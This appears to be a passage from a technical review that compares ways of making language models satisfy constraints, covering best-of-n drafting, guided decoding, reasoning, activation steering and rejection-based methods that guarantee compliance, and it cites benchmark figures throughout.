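Tu and colleagues' method takes nearly five times as long as greedy decoding to write a CommonGen sentence. In that time, ordinary sampling could produce about five different drafts, and a program could pick one with all the keywords. They did not test this, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Falcon-7B-Instruct included 88.7% of the keywords with greedy decoding and 93.3% with guidance. If it misses each keyword independently, about 58% of its unguided sentences and 73% of its guided ones contain all the keywords.

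If each draft had an independent 58% chance of being complete, at least one of five would be complete 99% of the time. But real drafts tend to fail on the same inputs. In Vasileva's tests, retrying gave only about two-fifths of the gain that independent attempts would. The same ratio here would give a success rate of about 75%, roughly the same as with guided decoding.

Lipkin and colleagues ran such a comparison on five tasks with formal rules. One method drew ten complete drafts and discarded those that failed the check, while the other guided five weighted drafts token by token. The table gives scores out of 100, with seconds per example in brackets.

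| Task | One ordinary draft | Ten drafts and a check | Five guided drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 53.0 (0.8) | 60.0 (2.8) | 60.8 (5.3) |
| Structured data in JSON | 68.3 (2.4) | 84.5 (6.2) | 90.3 (10.5) |
| Inferring a goal | 3.2 (1.1) | 20.5 (4.6) | 52.8 (2.6) |
| Designing molecules | 15.0 (0.5) | 53.9 (2.0) | 56.8 (1.5) |
| Matching a pattern | 57.0 (0.1) | 78.1 (0.3) | 99.0 (0.4) |

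For database queries, drafting and checking did about as well as guidance in half the time. For inferring goals, guidance did far better and was faster. The ordinary model almost never gets that task right, so ten drafts often include no correct answer. None of the tasks involves a constraint like politeness, where checks would be slower and less reliable.

Long texts also favour guidance. Suppose all ten sentences of a text must pass a check that half of the model's sentences pass. About one complete draft in a thousand will succeed, but a system that checks each sentence as it goes needs only about twenty sentences in total. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves a general version of this. To beat the average reward by ε with texts of *m* symbols, picking the best of *n* complete drafts requires

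$$n = e^{O(m\varepsilon^2)}$$

drafts, so the number grows exponentially with length. The proof assumes that the symbols are independent and that their rewards simply add up. Real text is less tidy, and a tone set in the first sentence usually carries over to the rest.

*FastGuide* (2026) provides the closest recent comparison at equal time, using diffusion language models. Guidance beat the best of several unguided drafts by 0.6 to 1.0 reward points but took 3.5 to 4.4 times as long. A faster version of guidance took 0.9 to 1.3 times as long as the unguided drafts and led by only 0.1 to 0.65 points, so most of the original advantage had come from the extra time.

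Extra drafts are useful only if the system can recognise a good one. In *Sampling for Quality*, ranking drafts by the model's own probabilities stopped helping after 16 drafts, at a success rate of 0.73. However, the most probable draft is not necessarily the most correct. Reranking in ConGenBench used a classifier instead, but only on the results of a beam search, which are often nearly identical.

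### Spending it on reasoning

A model can also use the extra time to reason before it answers, but early results suggested that this can make it worse at following instructions. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) found that asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the IFEval scores of 13 out of 14 models. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B scored 90.4% on IFEval and a version trained to reason scored 78.7%, although that training may have harmed the model in other ways. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) found slightly more forgotten instructions when Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 reasoned, but not necessarily when other models did.

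Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, isolated the effect of reasoning by switching it on and off in the same models. On IFEval, reasoning lowered the scores of five Qwen3 models by 0.6 to 3.5 points, while the scores of four Hunyuan models stayed the same or rose by up to 3.3 points. The Qwen3 averages combine larger changes in opposite directions. Compliance rose by 5.3 points on constraints that involve counting or organising the whole answer, and fell by 8.5 points on those that depend on exact form, such as avoiding commas. Much of that fall occurred because the answers were longer, and each extra sentence could break the constraint. Among answers of similar length, the loss was only about 2 points.

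Senthil Kumar sorted the constraints into these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, which would normally be a reason to doubt the grouping, but the same split appeared in all four Hunyuan models. Reasoning therefore seems worth the time for "write exactly six paragraphs" but not for "use no commas", which a program can enforce with almost no extra computation.

*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) directly compared reasoning with decoding methods on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, three established methods that adjust the model's activations or token probabilities scored 1 or 2 points below greedy decoding. Reasoning step by step gained 12 points on 200 questions. Having the model criticise and revise its answer gained 3.1 points on all 817 questions, but the same answers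 showed a loss of 3.9 points when GPT-6 Astra judged them. Sun could not recover the step-by-step answers to judge them again, so the 12-point gain depends on a single judge. None of the decoding methods used a written description either.

### Steering without an instruction

*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing a model's internal activations could replace the instruction. It used five constraints: write in lowercase, write one sentence, use no commas, end with a question, or end with exactly "Hope this helps!" The researchers ran each model on 1,014 questions with and without the instruction and recorded how its activations differed. They then added that difference to the activations while the model answered new questions with no instruction. This method uses the description only beforehand, to work out the adjustment.

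| Model | No control | Best steering method | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.2% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.5% | 28.0% | 90.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 0.5% | 34.0% | 89.9% |

Steering worked best for making text lowercase, a constraint that applies equally to every word. It never produced "Hope this helps!", probably because a constant change to the activations can't easily specify three particular words at a given point in the text.

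Steering did slightly better than prompting in long conversations where the model had to decide when to use a tool. On Qwen3-8B, steering succeeded in 63 of 600 conversations and prompting in 57. The gap was larger on Llama, with 42 successes to 28, but neither method succeeded often enough to be dependable. Cai and colleagues did not report combining steering with prompting, so their results don't show whether steering could strengthen an instruction that the model only partly follows.

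### Which methods give guarantees

An instruction, a steering vector and a satisfaction score all make compliance more likely but don't guarantee it. Raising the guidance weight λ doesn't guarantee it either, because the search can only choose among the candidates it considers, and all of them may violate the constraint. A guarantee requires a step that rejects every non-compliant text.

| Method | What it guarantees | Drawback |
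|---|---|---|
| Instruction or steering | Nothing | The model may ignore it |
| Description used as a score | Nothing | Slow, and only as good as the score |
| Deleting forbidden tokens | No finished text breaks the rule | Distorts the text and can lead to dead ends |
| Discarding drafts that fail a check | Every text it returns passes | May need any number of drafts |
| Automaton for required words | Every required word appears | Handles only rules about strings |

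Deleting tokens that would break a rule can leave a model unable to finish its text sensibly. Lipkin and colleagues give the example of a ban on words longer than five letters. A model can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but then has no sensible way to continue. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes models, especially small ones, that repeat themselves forever under such rules, producing text that never breaks the rule but is useless.

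*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that discarding drafts until one passes may take any number of tries. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) reduces the number of failed tries. When a draft fails, the system works out which other continuations of the same opening must also fail and avoids them. The texts it returns still follow the model's own distribution exactly.

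*Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (Cardei, Christopher and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim for toxicity, reporting no violations of its thresholds. After each step of a diffusion model, the system looks for the smallest change to the token probabilities that would bring the text's toxicity score under the threshold. The mathematics guarantees success only for convex constraints, roughly those where any blend of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable. A toxicity classifier doesn't behave like that, so the absence of violations is an experimental result. Even finding no violations in 1,000 texts would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%.

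### Where combining them helps

Instructing the model reduces the computation needed to guarantee that its output meets a constraint. If an instruction raises the share of drafts that pass a check from 10% to 90%, a system that discards failures needs 1.1 drafts on average instead of ten. Deleting forbidden tokens during decoding also does less harm after an instruction, because the model rarely gives those tokens high probability. For the same reason, the method of Lipkin and colleagues runs faster when the model is already likely to comply.

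The instruction also changes which texts count as natural. An exact sampling method therefore reproduces the instructed model's distribution, including any habits the instruction brings out, such as announcing that the text contains no commas. One remedy is to use separate prompts for proposing and weighting words, as DisCIPL does.

The survey *From Instruction to Output* predicts that future systems will combine prompts for flexibility, fine-tuning for consistency and decoding for reliability. This division of labour fits the experiments. The help-desk manager could put "be polite" in the prompt, have a program enforce the word limit, and use a classifier that takes her policy as input to choose among two or three drafts. None of this requires scoring the text against a description at every token. Token-level scoring is still worth trying when the model's weights are available, good drafts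 are rare, and the score can be used to identify a promising beginning.
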